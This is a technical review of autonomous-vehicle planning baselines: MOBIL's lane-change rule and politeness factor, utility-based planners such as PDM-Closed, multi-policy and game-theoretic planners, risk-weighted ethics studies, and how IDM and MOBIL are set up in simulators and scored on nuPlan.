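The new follower is speeding up because its current leader is 100 m ahead (35 + 5 + 60). After the lane change, its leader would be the ego vehicle, 35 m ahead and 2 m/s slower.

The follower would brake at 3.13 m/s², within the limit of 4 m/s², so the change meets the safety criterion. With a threshold of 0.2, the incentive criterion becomes 1.00 − 3.68p > 0.2, which requires p below about 0.22, so a driver with p = 0.2 changes lanes and one with p = 0.3 stays behind the slower car. If the follower were 30 m behind instead of 35 m, it would have to brake at 4.6 m/s², and the change would fail the safety criterion whatever the value of p.

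These results depend on which version of IDM is used. With the enhanced model, which reduces IDM's overreaction to cut-ins, the follower brakes at 1.9 m/s² instead of 3.1 m/s², and the limit on p rises to about 0.33. The effect on safety is larger, because the enhanced model rarely brakes much harder than the comfortable deceleration of 2 m/s², so a b_safe of 4 m/s² rules out almost no lane changes. If the ego vehicle holds its speed, it could pull in less than 6 m ahead of the faster car and still pass the safety test. A study that switches to the enhanced model therefore has to lower b_safe as well.

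### Keeping right

Where drivers must keep right, Treiber and Kesting add a bias to the threshold for moves to the left and subtract it for moves to the right. With a threshold of 0.2 m/s² and a bias of 0.3 m/s², moving left requires a weighted gain of more than 0.5 m/s², while moving right is allowed at any loss below 0.1 m/s². Le Maitre and Prorok (2020), in *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic*, require the bias to be larger than the threshold. Otherwise, a car alone on the road, which gains nothing by changing lanes, would never return to the right. If the move in the worked example were to the left, this bias would lower the limit on p from 0.22 to 0.14.

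The full European version also discourages passing on the right. Khan, Basaras and colleagues explain in *Analyzing Cooperative Lane Change Models for Connected Vehicles* that it adjusts the acceleration calculated for the right lane so that a car gains little by overtaking there. This restriction does not apply below a critical speed, when traffic counts as congested.

Politeness can also encourage a lane change on such roads, because the old follower may gain from it. Suppose the ego vehicle is in the left lane at 25 m/s, and a car 60 m behind it is travelling at 30 m/s. The follower is braking at 2.8 m/s² but would accelerate at 0.5 m/s² if the lane were clear, a gain of 3.3 m/s². With p = 0.2, this adds 0.66 m/s² to the incentive. Even with no keep-right bias, the ego vehicle would move over if doing so reduced its own acceleration by up to 0.46 m/s². Treiber and Kesting (2009), in *Modeling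 Lane-Changing Decisions with MOBIL*, describe this as a "pushy" driver inducing a slower one to move over.

### What the politeness factor means

With p = 0, the ego vehicle changes lanes whenever its own gain exceeds the threshold and the safety test allows it, as in most other lane-change models. With p = 1, the case MOBIL's name describes, the followers' losses count as much as the ego vehicle's gain, so it changes lanes only if the combined acceleration of all the cars involved rises by more than the threshold. For values between 0 and 1, the followers' losses count for less than the ego vehicle's gain. Ignoring the threshold, a driver with p = 0.2 will impose up to 5 m/s² of lost acceleration on the followers to gain 1 m/s².

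The politeness factor p can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Georgantas (2016), in *Vehicle path and traffic flow optimization via lane changing*, restates the 2007 reasoning that drivers with p above 1 would change lanes to their own disadvantage if doing so helped the cars behind enough. A negative p makes other drivers' losses count in favour of a change. *Collective behavior and emergent risks* (2017) calls a driver with negative p a "malicious driver", while Le Maitre and Prorok describe such a driver as aggressive.

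It is doubtful that p is an ethical weight or that p = 1 is impartial, although Georgantas also describes p as a degree of altruism. MOBIL adds up accelerations at a single instant, for at most three cars. In the worked example, the follower's loss of 3.7 m/s² would be brief, since it only has to slow down a little and let the gap open. The ego vehicle might then drive 2 or 3 m/s faster for several minutes. A driver with p = 1 would reject this change even though it could reduce the two cars' total delay. Cars further back, which may also have to brake, don't count at all. The value of p also doesn't control how much danger the ego vehicle may impose, because the same safety criterion applies at every value.

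Researchers choose p for convenience or performance. *Driving Intention Recognition and Lane Change Prediction on the Highway* (2019) treats it as a setting for a region's normal traffic and uses 0.35. Alizadeh and colleagues gave the new follower a weight of 1 and the old follower 0.5 because MOBIL performed best with those values. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) took standard MOBIL values from the literature rather than fitting them to its more than 16 hours of recorded motorway driving, because the recordings contained few lane changes and any error in the fitted car-following model would have carried over into the lane-change settings.

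In simulated traffic, the politeness factor p is a traffic parameter like IDM's time gap. It becomes an ethical matter when a company sets it for a real automated car, because it affects how delay is shared between the car's passengers and the people behind them.

Measuring p in human drivers is difficult. Kesting and colleagues report that simulated lane changes in the 2007 work looked realistic with p from about 0.2 upwards. Gong, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of the Energy Efficiency in a Mixed Traffic with Automated Vehicles*, tried to estimate p from 31,654 real lane changes in Michigan. In each one, a car pulled in ahead of a vehicle with sensors, which became the new follower. They had no measurements of the old follower, so they left it out and set the threshold to zero. Most of their estimates were between −1 and 1.

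The negative estimates need not indicate hostile drivers. Someone who moves into a slower lane to turn off loses acceleration and may also make the new follower brake. Such a change meets the incentive criterion only if p is negative, and Gong and colleagues did not exclude changes made to follow a route. Their data also omit the opportunities that polite drivers turned down. Each recorded change shows only that the incentive was above the threshold, which bounds p but does not determine its value.

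### Politeness in automated cars

Several studies have varied p to study how automated cars should behave. Khan and colleagues simulated a three-lane, 10 km motorway on which cars exchanged their positions and speeds. They tried p = 0, 0.5 and 1 with thresholds from 0 to 0.8 m/s². Lane changes were most frequent with p = 0 and dropped sharply once the threshold rose above zero. They also compared MOBIL with a rule based on common driver behaviour, in which cars change lanes to go faster and to make way for others. MOBIL led to less delay and braking overall, but more lane changes and higher fuel consumption.

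Le Maitre and Prorok got a different result when they simulated a motorway interchange with enhanced IDM and MOBIL, testing 36,000 combinations of settings. Varying p between 0 and 1 had no significant effect on the amount of traffic the road could carry, the number of lane changes or the average acceleration, whereas desired speed had a large effect on all three. The two findings are compatible because Khan and colleagues varied only p and the threshold, while Le Maitre and Prorok varied all the main settings together. Their desired speeds ranged from 40 to 100 mph, so a modest effect of politeness would be hard to detect. Their runs also lasted only two minutes, which left little time for a jam to build up.

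Average speed across all traffic can also rise without every group of cars benefiting equally. In *Non-local Evasive Overtaking of Downstream Incidents in Distributed Behavior Planning*, Kreidieh, Farid and Oguchi (2022) simulated a three-lane motorway with a stopped or slow vehicle on it and 20% of the cars automated. The politeness factor p was 0 for human drivers and 1 for automated cars. Average speed rose across all traffic, but near a stopped vehicle the automated cars were slower than cars in all-human traffic, and near a slow-moving one they gained less than average. They stayed in the blocked lane because leaving it would have disturbed cars in the next lane, which people who buy automated cars may not accept.

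The overall benefit of politeness also weakened as the share of automated cars grew. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026), which models a bottleneck without using MOBIL, similarly finds that the benefit from one kind of altruistic automated car levels off at high shares.

Georgantas followed individual MOBIL cars through a simulated Dutch motorway. With politeness p = 0.4 and a threshold of 1.0 m/s², one car stopped for about 40 seconds where its lane ended, waiting for a gap. With both values at 0.1, it did not get stuck. In congestion, another car took about 550 seconds with p = 0.4 and a threshold of 0.1 m/s², but 700 seconds with p = 0.8 and a threshold of 2.5 m/s². Each result comes from a single car, and both settings changed at once, so the runs do not isolate the effect of politeness. The threshold may well explain most of the second result, since 2.5 m/s² is more than the maximum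 acceleration of even the "aggressive" IDM driver.

### What the rule leaves out

Treiber and Kesting deliberately limited MOBIL to the last stage of a lane change, the decision whether to move now. Kesting and colleagues call this the operational stage. It follows a strategic stage, in which the driver works out which lane the route requires, and a tactical stage, in which the driver speeds up or slows down to reach a gap and other drivers may make room. A planner that consists only of IDM and MOBIL lacks the strategic and tactical stages.

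The worked example shows the effect of having no tactical stage. With the follower 30 m behind, the change fails the safety test at 25 m/s but would pass at 26 m/s, because the smaller speed difference reduces the minimum gap from 32 m to 27 m. A human driver might speed up a little first, but MOBIL only rejects the change, and IDM keeps braking gently for the slower car ahead. For the same reason, the model cannot drop back to use a gap further behind.

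MOBIL also doesn't model negotiation between drivers. It assumes that the new follower will stay in its lane and brake, but real drivers have other options. Khan and colleagues describe a German experiment in which 20 people drove in a shared simulator. When a slow car blocked a driver's lane and a faster car was approaching in the next lane, most drivers pulled out if the faster car had a free lane to move into, and most drivers of the faster car did move over. If that lane was occupied, most waited. MOBIL would treat the two cases alike because it doesn't consider whether the follower can change lanes.

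Cars that decide at the same moment can also interfere with each other. Two cars on either side of an empty lane can each pass the safety and incentive tests and move into the same space. *Collective behavior and emergent risks* takes steps to prevent a related problem, in which all the cars switch into one lane together and leave the others empty.

The rule considers only the next instant, so it reacts late to slow traffic far ahead. For a normal driver at 25 m/s, a queue moving at 10 m/s reduces the IDM acceleration by only 0.2 m/s² when it is 400 m away. That does not exceed the usual threshold, so the queue alone does not yet trigger a lane change. By the time the incentive is large enough, the next lane may be full of cars avoiding the same queue. Khan and colleagues conclude that neither MOBIL nor the rule they compared it with plans for the next 500 m or 1 km.

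For a planner, MOBIL's most serious omission is the route. Its incentive criterion has no term for lane changes the ego vehicle must make, so it gives a car in a fast left lane no incentive to move towards its exit. Politeness adds to the problem by making cars less likely to make the lane changes their routes require, according to the 2007 paper as cited by Kreidieh and colleagues.

### The usual additions

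The simplest way to handle mandatory lane changes is to drop the incentive criterion and keep only the safety test. Hoel and colleagues used this rule for a baseline truck heading for an exit. The vehicle changes towards the required lane whenever the safety test allows, but the rule gives it no way to create a gap, and in dense merging traffic one may never appear.

Kreidieh and colleagues instead add an incentive that grows as the exit gets closer. They place an imaginary stopped car level with the exit in the lane next to the exit lane, and further back in lanes that are more than one change away. IDM then calculates how much acceleration the ego vehicle would gain by moving out from behind it. For a normal driver at 25 m/s, this gain is 0.07 m/s² at 1,000 m, 0.29 at 500 m and 1.15 at 250 m. The early values are too small to outweigh a faster lane, so they multiply them by 100 and turn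 politeness off. Over the last kilometre, they also fade out the ordinary incentive to go faster for cars heading to the exit, because it sometimes made cars miss the exit.

Distant jams are handled in a similar way, with imaginary cars placed at the tail of the jam and moving at the average speed of the traffic there. This assumes the ego vehicle receives data about the jam by radio. Combined with p = 1, this method often raised average speed more than politeness alone and shared the benefit more evenly between automated and human-driven cars.

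Full traffic simulators use more elaborate lane-change models. Erdmann (2013) describes the one in SUMO, an open-source simulator, as a hierarchy of strategic, cooperative, tactical and regulatory motives. Earlier versions of the model had produced unrealistic jams at motorway ramps and where motorways split. According to Khan and colleagues, when another car blocks a lane change in SUMO, the cars involved adjust their speeds to make room. Erdmann counts 1,620 lines of code for lane changing, compared with 250 for car following.

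## Utility-based planners: scoring candidate manoeuvres and taking the best

MOBIL compares two options, staying in lane and changing, by the accelerations they would cause at one instant. A utility-based planner compares more options and looks several seconds ahead. It repeats four steps, usually several times a second:

1. It generates candidates, which can be whole manoeuvres such as "merge now" and "wait", or exact trajectories.
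2. It predicts where the surrounding road users will go.
3. It scores the outcome of each candidate with a utility function, typically a weighted sum of progress, safety and comfort.
4. It starts to carry out the candidate with the highest score.

Many papers write the function as a cost and take the lowest value, which amounts to the same thing.

MOBIL is close to the simplest possible utility-based planner, but it predicts only the followers' immediate reactions. Reinforcement learning also needs a numerical function, the reward, but uses it during training to produce a policy. The policy turns a situation directly into an action, so the trained planner needn't compare candidates on the road. A utility-based planner uses its function while it drives, so an engineer can change one weight and see different behaviour in the next run without retraining.

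Some planners fall between the two. *Freeway Merging in Congested Traffic based on Multipolicy Decision Making* (2017) describes one that chooses among several driving policies, as a utility-based planner would, but scores them with a value function learned in advance instead of simulating each policy's outcome.

Utility-based planners also differ in how they generate candidates. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, built sixteen planners by combining four ways of choosing a path with four ways of moving along it. One of the methods for moving along the path, the lattice method, draws many smooth curves that end at different sideways positions and speeds, discards those that would hit something and takes the best-scoring of the rest. Another uses a solver instead of a fixed list of candidates. The solver adjusts the steering and acceleration from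 several starting guesses, such as passing on the left or braking, and the planner keeps the best-scoring solution without a collision. Both methods use the same scoring terms.

### How the weights decide a merge

Suppose a car on a ramp has two candidates, with these predicted outcomes:

| | Progress | Crash probability | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go now | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Wait | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

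If progress has a weight of 1, discomfort a weight of 0.5 and a crash a weight of w, going now scores 1.0 − 0.15 − 0.01w, or 0.85 − 0.01w, and waiting scores 0.55 − 0.001w. The two scores are equal when w = 0.30/0.009, or about 33. A planner with a crash weight of 30 therefore merges at once, while one with a crash weight of 40 waits, even though both use the same candidates, forecasts and formula.

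If the discomfort weight rises from 0.5 to 2, both candidates score 0.4 before the crash term, so the planner waits at any crash weight above zero.

A crash weight can also only be interpreted alongside the crash probabilities. A 1% chance of crashing at every merge is far more than anyone would accept on a real road. If both probabilities were 10,000 times smaller, the planner's choice would change at a crash weight of about 333,000, and a weight of 100, which is cautious in the table above, would have almost no effect.

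A "utility-based baseline" is therefore undefined until its weights are given, along with its candidates and forecasts. A researcher could unintentionally choose weights that make such a baseline timid or reckless, and then beat it. For example, one of Look's planners keeps to a fixed path and searches for the best-scoring way to move along it over time. With weights tuned on nuPlan, it scored 82 in closed loop on a standard set of scenarios. With weights tuned on recorded scenes from another dataset and then copied to a photorealistic simulator, it barely accelerated from its starting speed of 1 m/s and completed little of the route. The second test was also harder because the planner had to rely on a neural network's interpretation of camera images, but Look attributes the slow driving to the weights. Beating only this baseline in that simulator would be very weak evidence for a new method.

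### PDM-Closed step by step

PDM-Closed is an unusually well documented planner of this kind and a common baseline on nuPlan. Dauner and colleagues designed it after trying to tune plain IDM and finding that any single desired speed made it too aggressive in some scenarios or too slow in others. PDM-Closed therefore tries several speeds at every step and keeps whichever works best. *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* lists the exact settings.

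The planner first searches the map for the shortest sequence of lanes along the route and extracts the centre line. It then forecasts the motion of the nearest 50 vehicles, 25 pedestrians and 10 cyclists over the next eight seconds, assuming that each keeps its present speed and direction. It also treats up to 50 static objects, and any junction on the route that has a red light, as obstacles.

Next, IDM generates 15 candidates, each four seconds long, by combining five desired speeds (20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of the speed limit) with three lines to follow (the centre line and the parallel lines 1 m to either side). PDM-Closed also gives IDM a higher maximum acceleration than the plain IDM baseline in the same study (1.5 m/s² instead of 1.0) and a higher δ (10 instead of 4). On an open road at 90% of its desired speed, a car with these settings still accelerates at 0.98 m/s², compared with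 0.34 for the baseline.

The car never follows a planned line exactly, so the planner then runs every candidate through a copy of nuPlan's controller and car model and scores the simulated movement. The scoring function closely resembles nuPlan's closed-loop score, with the same penalties for serious faults and the same weights for time to collision (5), progress (5) and comfort (2). It leaves out the speed limit, which the candidates respect anyway, and the minimum-progress rule, which depends on how far the human driver went. It measures progress relative to the fastest candidate that avoids the serious faults.

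With these weights, a candidate that makes full progress but comes too close to a collision scores (0 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.58. One that makes 60% of that progress without any fault scores (5 + 3 + 2)/12, or 0.83. Breaking the time-to-collision limit lowers the score as much as giving up all progress, so the planner will choose almost any slowdown that avoids it.

PDM-Closed has no term for the probability of a crash. Its forecast puts each road user in one place at each moment, so a candidate either hits something or doesn't. Progress cannot make up for a forecast collision that is the ego vehicle's fault. But a candidate that narrowly misses everything loses no points for the chance that the forecast is wrong, unless it also breaks the time-to-collision limit. The "go now" merge in the example, with its 1% crash risk, would probably count as perfectly safe.

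Finally, the planner outputs the candidate with the highest score. If the forecast shows even this one colliding within two seconds, the planner makes an emergency stop instead.

Dauner and colleagues removed parts of PDM-Closed to see what each contributed. In reactive traffic, its score fell from 92 to 89 without the sideways lines, to 88 without the choice of speeds and to 86 without the forecasts. The version without a choice of speeds still scored far above plain IDM's 77, so some of the advantage over IDM must come from elsewhere. The livelier settings are one likely source.

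The planner never changes lane because every candidate stays within 1 m of the centre line. Dauner and colleagues explain that attempted lane changes often ended in a collision while the car was between two lanes, which nuPlan penalises heavily. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) describes the resulting behaviour as overly conservative and adds a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which takes over when all 15 candidates score zero. The combined planner then simulates each of the policy's highest-ranked actions for one second and chooses among them by score.

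At every step, PDM-Closed picks roughly the trajectory that the benchmark would score highest, because its scoring function is so similar to the benchmark's. That is reasonable engineering, but it puts planners built on a different definition of good driving at a disadvantage. The disadvantage may be small, since the best of Look's planners, which all use their own cost functions, came within three points of PDM-Closed on the standard scenarios. However, Look had tuned their weights on 84 training scenarios to maximise the nuPlan score, so the benchmark influenced those planners too.

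### More candidates or better forecasts

Scoring more than fifteen candidates can make the planner perform worse. In *LLM-ASSIST*, Sharan, Pittaluga and colleagues (2024) tried 8,505 by also varying IDM's other settings, such as the time gap and the maximum acceleration. With log replay, the score fell from 92.5 to 77.8. The car made slightly more progress, but the share of runs that stayed within the time-to-collision limit dropped from 93% to 63%.

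Sharan and colleagues suspect the constant-speed forecasts, which fits a familiar problem with picking the best of many estimates. Some candidates score well only because the forecast is wrong, for example when it predicts that a gap will stay open but the gap will in fact close. A set of 15 coarse candidates may include none of these, but a set of thousands will usually include several, and the planner is likely to choose one of them because they have the highest scores.

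Extra candidates can help when they add a new kind of manoeuvre. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2025) extends PDM-Closed into SPDM, a planner that also fits smooth curves into the other lanes along the route. In one scene where the ego vehicle had to make several lane changes to reach its goal, SPDM's candidates included a lane change, but those from four learned methods did not.

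The same study tested how much planners would gain from more accurate forecasts. The researchers gave the true future movements of other road users to planners that combine learned forecasts with scoring or optimisation, but the planners did not drive better. In one case, a planner with perfect forecasts hit a pedestrian whom it had avoided when using its own inaccurate ones.

Forecasts are still useful, since PDM-Closed lost six points without them. More likely, these planners made poor use of the forecasts they had. A scoring function that adapted in training to one predictor's typical errors may well score manoeuvres badly when those errors disappear.

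### Letting the other cars react

PDM-Closed uses one forecast for all 15 candidates, so the forecast car behind keeps the same speed whether or not the ego vehicle pulls out in front of it. Multi-policy decision-making (MPDM), which Cunningham, Galceran and colleagues introduced in *MPDM* in 2015, removes this limitation. Its candidates are policies, such as keeping to the lane or changing left, that keep responding to traffic as they run. The planner assumes that every other car is also following one of a small set of policies. It simulates all the cars together under each of its own candidate policies, scores the results and adopts the policy with the best score.

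Considering only a few policies makes the calculation possible. *Safe Trajectory Generation for Complex Urban Environments Using Spatio-temporal Semantic Corridor* (2019), which uses MPDM to choose manoeuvres, explains that the full problem, where every car can do anything and its intentions are hidden, quickly becomes intractable as the number of cars grows. The simulation is also deliberately simple, and each car in it uses something like an idealised steering and speed controller.

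*EPSILON* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same idea. Its planner examines only selected branches of what the ego vehicle and the other cars might do, and a second stage turns the chosen behaviour into a smooth trajectory. It was tested both in simulation and in dense city traffic, as few other planners in this field have been. May Mobility, a commercial operator, says in *Autonomy at Scale* (2023) that its cars use MPDM.

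This kind of simulation needs a driver model for the other cars, and IDM is a convenient choice. It runs fast, it responds when the ego vehicle cuts in, and its parameters can represent different drivers. Hoel et al. and Sunberg et al. both used it this way, together with MOBIL. Distelzweig et al. also used IDM for their "perfect" forecasts in nuPlan's reactive traffic, which itself runs on IDM.

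The choice of driver model can reverse a decision. Suppose the ego vehicle wants to merge at 20 m/s, 25 m ahead of a car doing 27 m/s, and then hold its speed. Under a constant-speed forecast, the other car hits it from behind after 3.6 seconds, so a planner that penalises every forecast collision would reject the merge. If the forecast uses IDM with the "normal" values instead, the other car brakes and avoids a collision, so the planner may accept the merge.

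The IDM forecast is more accurate here, since an attentive driver could avoid the collision by slowing at only about 1 m/s². But IDM overreacts to the cut-in, initially braking at about 21 m/s², so a planner that also penalises braking by others, as a polite one should, would reject the merge. If the real driver is looking at a phone, the constant-speed forecast is the accurate one.

### Uncertain intentions

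The planner can partly predict whether a driver will brake from how the car has been moving. Galceran, Cunningham and colleagues extended MPDM in this way in *Multipolicy Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving via Changepoint-based Behavior Prediction*. Their planner searches each nearby car's recent movements for changepoints, moments when the car seems to have switched from one policy to another, and estimates how likely the car is to be following each policy now. It then draws samples from those probabilities, simulates each sample with each of its own policies and carries out the policy with the highest average reward. Galceran and colleagues tested the prediction method on tracks their vehicle had recorded in real traffic, but tested the resulting decisions only in simulated motorway traffic.

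In the merge example, suppose the 1% crash probability for "go now" is an average of two cases: no risk if the driver behind makes room, and a 5% risk if that driver holds speed. The planner initially estimates a 20% chance that the driver will hold speed. With a crash weight of 40, going now scores 0.45 and waiting scores 0.51, so the planner waits. If the driver then eases off a little and the estimate drops to 10%, going now scores 0.65 and the planner merges. The weights and candidates are the same, so the change comes entirely from the estimate of what the driver intends.

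The number of possible futures grows very quickly if the planner also considers switching policies later. Haggenmiller and Olson's *Monte-Carlo Policy-Tree Decision Making* addresses this by combining MPDM with Monte Carlo tree search, which devotes more computing time to the more promising sequences.

### When other drivers also choose

All these planners model other drivers as following rules. A game-theoretic planner instead assumes that other drivers maximise their own utilities, given what they expect the ego vehicle to do.

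Lin and Tian (2025), in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, illustrate the idea with a car that can yield or accelerate while another merges early or late. Yielding is worth 2 to the first car if the other merges early and 5 if it merges late. Accelerating is worth 1 and 3 in the same two cases. Yielding scores higher in both, so the first car should yield and doesn't need to predict when the other will merge. Lin and Tian note that such clear cases are rare in traffic.

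A more typical merge might have the payoffs below, made up for illustration, with the ego vehicle's payoff first in each pair.

| | Other driver yields | Other driver holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle goes | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Ego vehicle waits | 1, 1 | 1, 3 |

Here each side's best choice depends on what the other does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing only its own. This merge has two equilibria. Either the ego vehicle goes and the other driver yields, or the ego vehicle waits and the other driver holds speed. The payoffs alone don't determine which will happen.

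One way to decide which vehicle goes is to treat the merge as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader chooses first and a follower responds. The ego vehicle goes if it leads and waits if the other driver leads, so the designer's assumption about who leads determines the outcome, as the crash weight did earlier. If both act as leaders, both go and each receives a payoff of zero.

*Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang et al., 2025) describes BIBeR, a complete planner of this type. SPDM supplies up to 128 candidate trajectories for the ego vehicle, using IDM to set the speeds along them. A learned predictor supplies five possible trajectories for each surrounding vehicle. Each trajectory has a weight and a score, which rewards progress and comfort and penalises colliding with other vehicles' likely trajectories or coming too close to them. In each of ten rounds, the planner goes through the vehicles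 in turn and increases the weights of the trajectories that score best given the other vehicles' current weights. The ego vehicle then drives its best trajectory.

Real drivers may not behave as the game predicts, so BIBeR also compares each nearby vehicle's actual movement with two forecasts, one from the game and one from the original predictor. If the game's forecast has been less accurate, the planner adjusts that vehicle's weights more slowly and so stays closer to the original forecast.

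On a set of ordinary scenarios, BIBeR scored 62 before the first round, 90 after it and 91 after ten. The first jump is weak evidence for game theory, because the planner had not scored its candidates before then. SPDM is a more useful comparison because it scores its candidates without letting anyone react to them. In 30 lane-change scenarios with IDM traffic, a version of BIBeR adapted to that traffic scored 84.5 and SPDM 84.1. When a learned traffic model drove the other cars, standard BIBeR scored 70 and SPDM 63. Modelling the other drivers' choices seems to help, but mainly when the traffic behaves more like human drivers than IDM traffic does.

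Researchers often test game-theoretic planners in IDM traffic. In *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025), for example, the ego vehicle joins a road with five IDM cars, whose driving styles differ in settings such as the time gap. These cars only follow the IDM formula and have no utilities. A successful merge therefore shows that the planner can handle IDM drivers, which is weaker evidence than success among drivers who weigh their options.

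### Whose risk counts

The merge example uses a single crash weight without specifying whose injuries it covers. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) calculate risk, defined as the expected severity of a collision, separately for the ego vehicle and every other road user. These risks can differ because a crash between a car and a cyclist is much worse for the cyclist, or because one road user can't see the other well, as when a car overtakes through someone's blind spot.

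They compared three versions of one planner. The egoistic version minimises the risk to the ego vehicle, the altruistic version minimises the risk to others, and the collective version minimises the average of the two. All three also try to keep to a set path and speed.

In the merge example, suppose injuries to the ego vehicle's occupants justify a crash weight of 20. With that weight, the egoistic planner merges. If a crash would be equally bad for the other driver, the average is still 20 and the collective planner merges too. If it would be three times as bad for the other driver, the average is 40 and the collective planner waits. Averaging therefore makes the planner more cautious only when a crash would be worse for the others than for the ego vehicle's occupants.

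Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated 683 scenarios, 547 of them at T-junctions and the rest involving merging or motorway driving. The collective version reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3% compared with the egoistic version, but raised the ego vehicle's risk by 7.5 to 8.7%. The altruistic version did worst overall because it exposed the ego vehicle to much more risk without consistently making other road users much safer than the collective version did.

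The researchers compared the collective planner only with other versions of itself, so the results do not show how it compares with IDM, MOBIL or PDM-Closed. The percentages are changes in a calculated risk that the planner is designed to minimise, not in the number of crashes. The other road users never reacted to the ego vehicle, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain those road users were about its movements. Even so, the results suggest that a planner can take other people's risk into account while leaving its passengers only modestly worse off, which is easier to defend than the extra delay that MOBIL's politeness can impose.

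*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ethical scores outside the planner. A separate supervisor monitors an ordinary planner and controller and calculates three scores between 0 and 1. The policymaker's score falls when the car crosses into the oncoming lane, the cyclist's when the car stays too close, and the driver's when the car is stuck behind someone for too long. If any score drops below 0.7, the supervisor triggers a new plan.

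They tested this in one scene, where the car comes up behind a slow cyclist on a narrow two-way road. Without the supervisor, the same controller followed the cyclist all the way and took 35 seconds to reach the goal. With the supervisor, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds, the car overtook through the oncoming lane, and the trip took 18 seconds. One scene cannot show that the method makes good decisions in general, and a much simpler rule, such as "overtake after ten seconds if the road is clear", might have done the same.

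In a weighted sum, a large gain for the driver can outweigh a small loss for the cyclist, whereas thresholds require each person's score to be acceptable on its own. In this scene, following the cyclist gradually lowered two of the scores and overtaking lowered the third, so no plan satisfied everyone throughout. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the supervisor detects such conflicts but does not resolve them. The car could overtake because the planner temporarily reduced its penalty for entering the oncoming lane, so the ethical decision still depended on the size of one weight.

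## Where the baselines are used and how well they score

Several of the most widely used research simulators have IDM or MOBIL built in, but they differ in which cars the models control, what parameters they use and what extra rules they add. The "IDM" that a planner beats in one simulator may therefore be quite different from the "IDM" in another.

### IDM and MOBIL in the research simulators

The Farama Foundation maintains highway-env, a small open-source motorway simulator. *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.behavior* defines a vehicle that uses IDM for its speed and MOBIL for its lane changes, and this is the default for every car except the ego vehicle. Researchers can adjust MOBIL's politeness factor, threshold and b_safe through named settings listed in the documentation.

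The default driver is an unusual mixture. Its acceleration a is 3 m/s² and its comfortable deceleration b is 5 m/s², compared with 2 and 3 m/s² for the "aggressive" driver that Kesting and colleagues proposed. With a desired speed of 120 km/h, it would get from rest to 100 km/h in about 11 seconds, roughly half the time the "normal" driver needs. But it also keeps a standing gap of 5 m, more than the "timid" driver's 4 m. (The code adds a car's length to this figure, probably because it measures distances between the centres of vehicles.)

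The high values of a and b also weaken the part of the formula that makes IDM brake early for slower traffic. For a car travelling at 25 m/s and closing on the car ahead at 5 m/s, that part adds 16 m to the desired gap, compared with 37 m for the normal driver. Traffic in highway-env therefore tends to brake later and harder than IDM traffic with ordinary settings, and a planner that learns to merge there may come to rely on this late, hard braking.

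By default, SUMO uses a modified version of an older car-following model by Stefan Krauss instead of IDM, and the lane-change rules that Erdmann described instead of MOBIL. Users can select IDM, so "SUMO traffic" is ambiguous unless a study names the model.

MetaDrive, a simulator for reinforcement-learning research, controls its ordinary traffic with IDM and its own rules for choosing lanes. It can also run recordings of real driving, and Karnchanachari and colleagues report that the ScenarioNet project connected it to nuPlan's data.

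Waymax recreates scenes from Waymo's recordings and can use IDM to drive the surrounding cars along their recorded paths. *CarPLAN* (2026) uses Waymax as a second benchmark alongside nuPlan and reports separate rates for arriving, leaving the road, colliding and making progress. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) chose not to use Waymax in *CaRL* because Waymo has not published the route information that a planner needs. Some researchers instead give the planner the human driver's path, which can reveal the right lane in advance and leave little to decide except the speed.

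The table compares nuPlan's two IDM programs, the baseline planner and the reactive traffic, with three others that studies also call IDM.

| Program | What it drives | Lane choice | Notable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan baseline, as Dauner and colleagues ran it | Ego vehicle | Centre line of the route, no lane changes | a = 1.0 m/s² |
| nuPlan reactive traffic | Other vehicles | Centre line of the lane | Starts from recorded positions and speeds |
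| Hoel and colleagues, open highway | Ego truck | Stays in its lane | Serves as "minimum performance" |
| Hoel and colleagues, motorway exit | Ego truck | Moves right whenever MOBIL's safety test allows | No incentive criterion |
| highway-env default traffic | Other vehicles | Full MOBIL rule | a = 3 m/s², b = 5 m/s² |

IDM's score can differ between versions even on the same benchmark. In nuPlan's 2023 competition, the organisers' version scored 72 in reactive traffic, while Dauner and colleagues' version scored 77 on a similar set of scenarios. They attribute the difference to settings.

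### What the nuPlan score counts

Written as a formula, nuPlan's closed-loop score for one run is

score = 100 × M × (5T + 5P + 4V + 2C)/16

T, P, V and C are scores between 0 and 1 for time to collision, progress, keeping to the speed limit and comfort. M is the product of four multipliers. Two, for staying on the drivable area and making progress, can only be 0 or 1. The other two, for at-fault collisions and driving direction, can also be 0.5. A planner's overall score is the average over all runs.

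A planner that fails nuPlan's time-to-collision test loses 31 points. The comfort limits, derived from human driving, include 4.05 m/s² for braking and 2.40 m/s² for acceleration. IDM can therefore lose the 12.5 points for comfort by overreacting when another car cuts in, and it could lose all 100 by failing to brake in time.

The formula does not include red lights or stop signs. A planner could in principle run every red light and still get a full score, as long as it never came too close to anyone. Jaeger and colleagues found that the human driver in the recordings often appears to ignore red lights and stop signs, partly because of labelling errors.

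A score of 100 is also unattainable in practice. The human driver's trajectory scores only about 94 with log replay, partly because nuPlan's standard controller sometimes drifts off the intended path. When Jaeger and colleagues replaced the controller with perfect tracking, the trajectory scored 96.4. The best possible score may be slightly higher than that, because the human drivers lost points for speeding.

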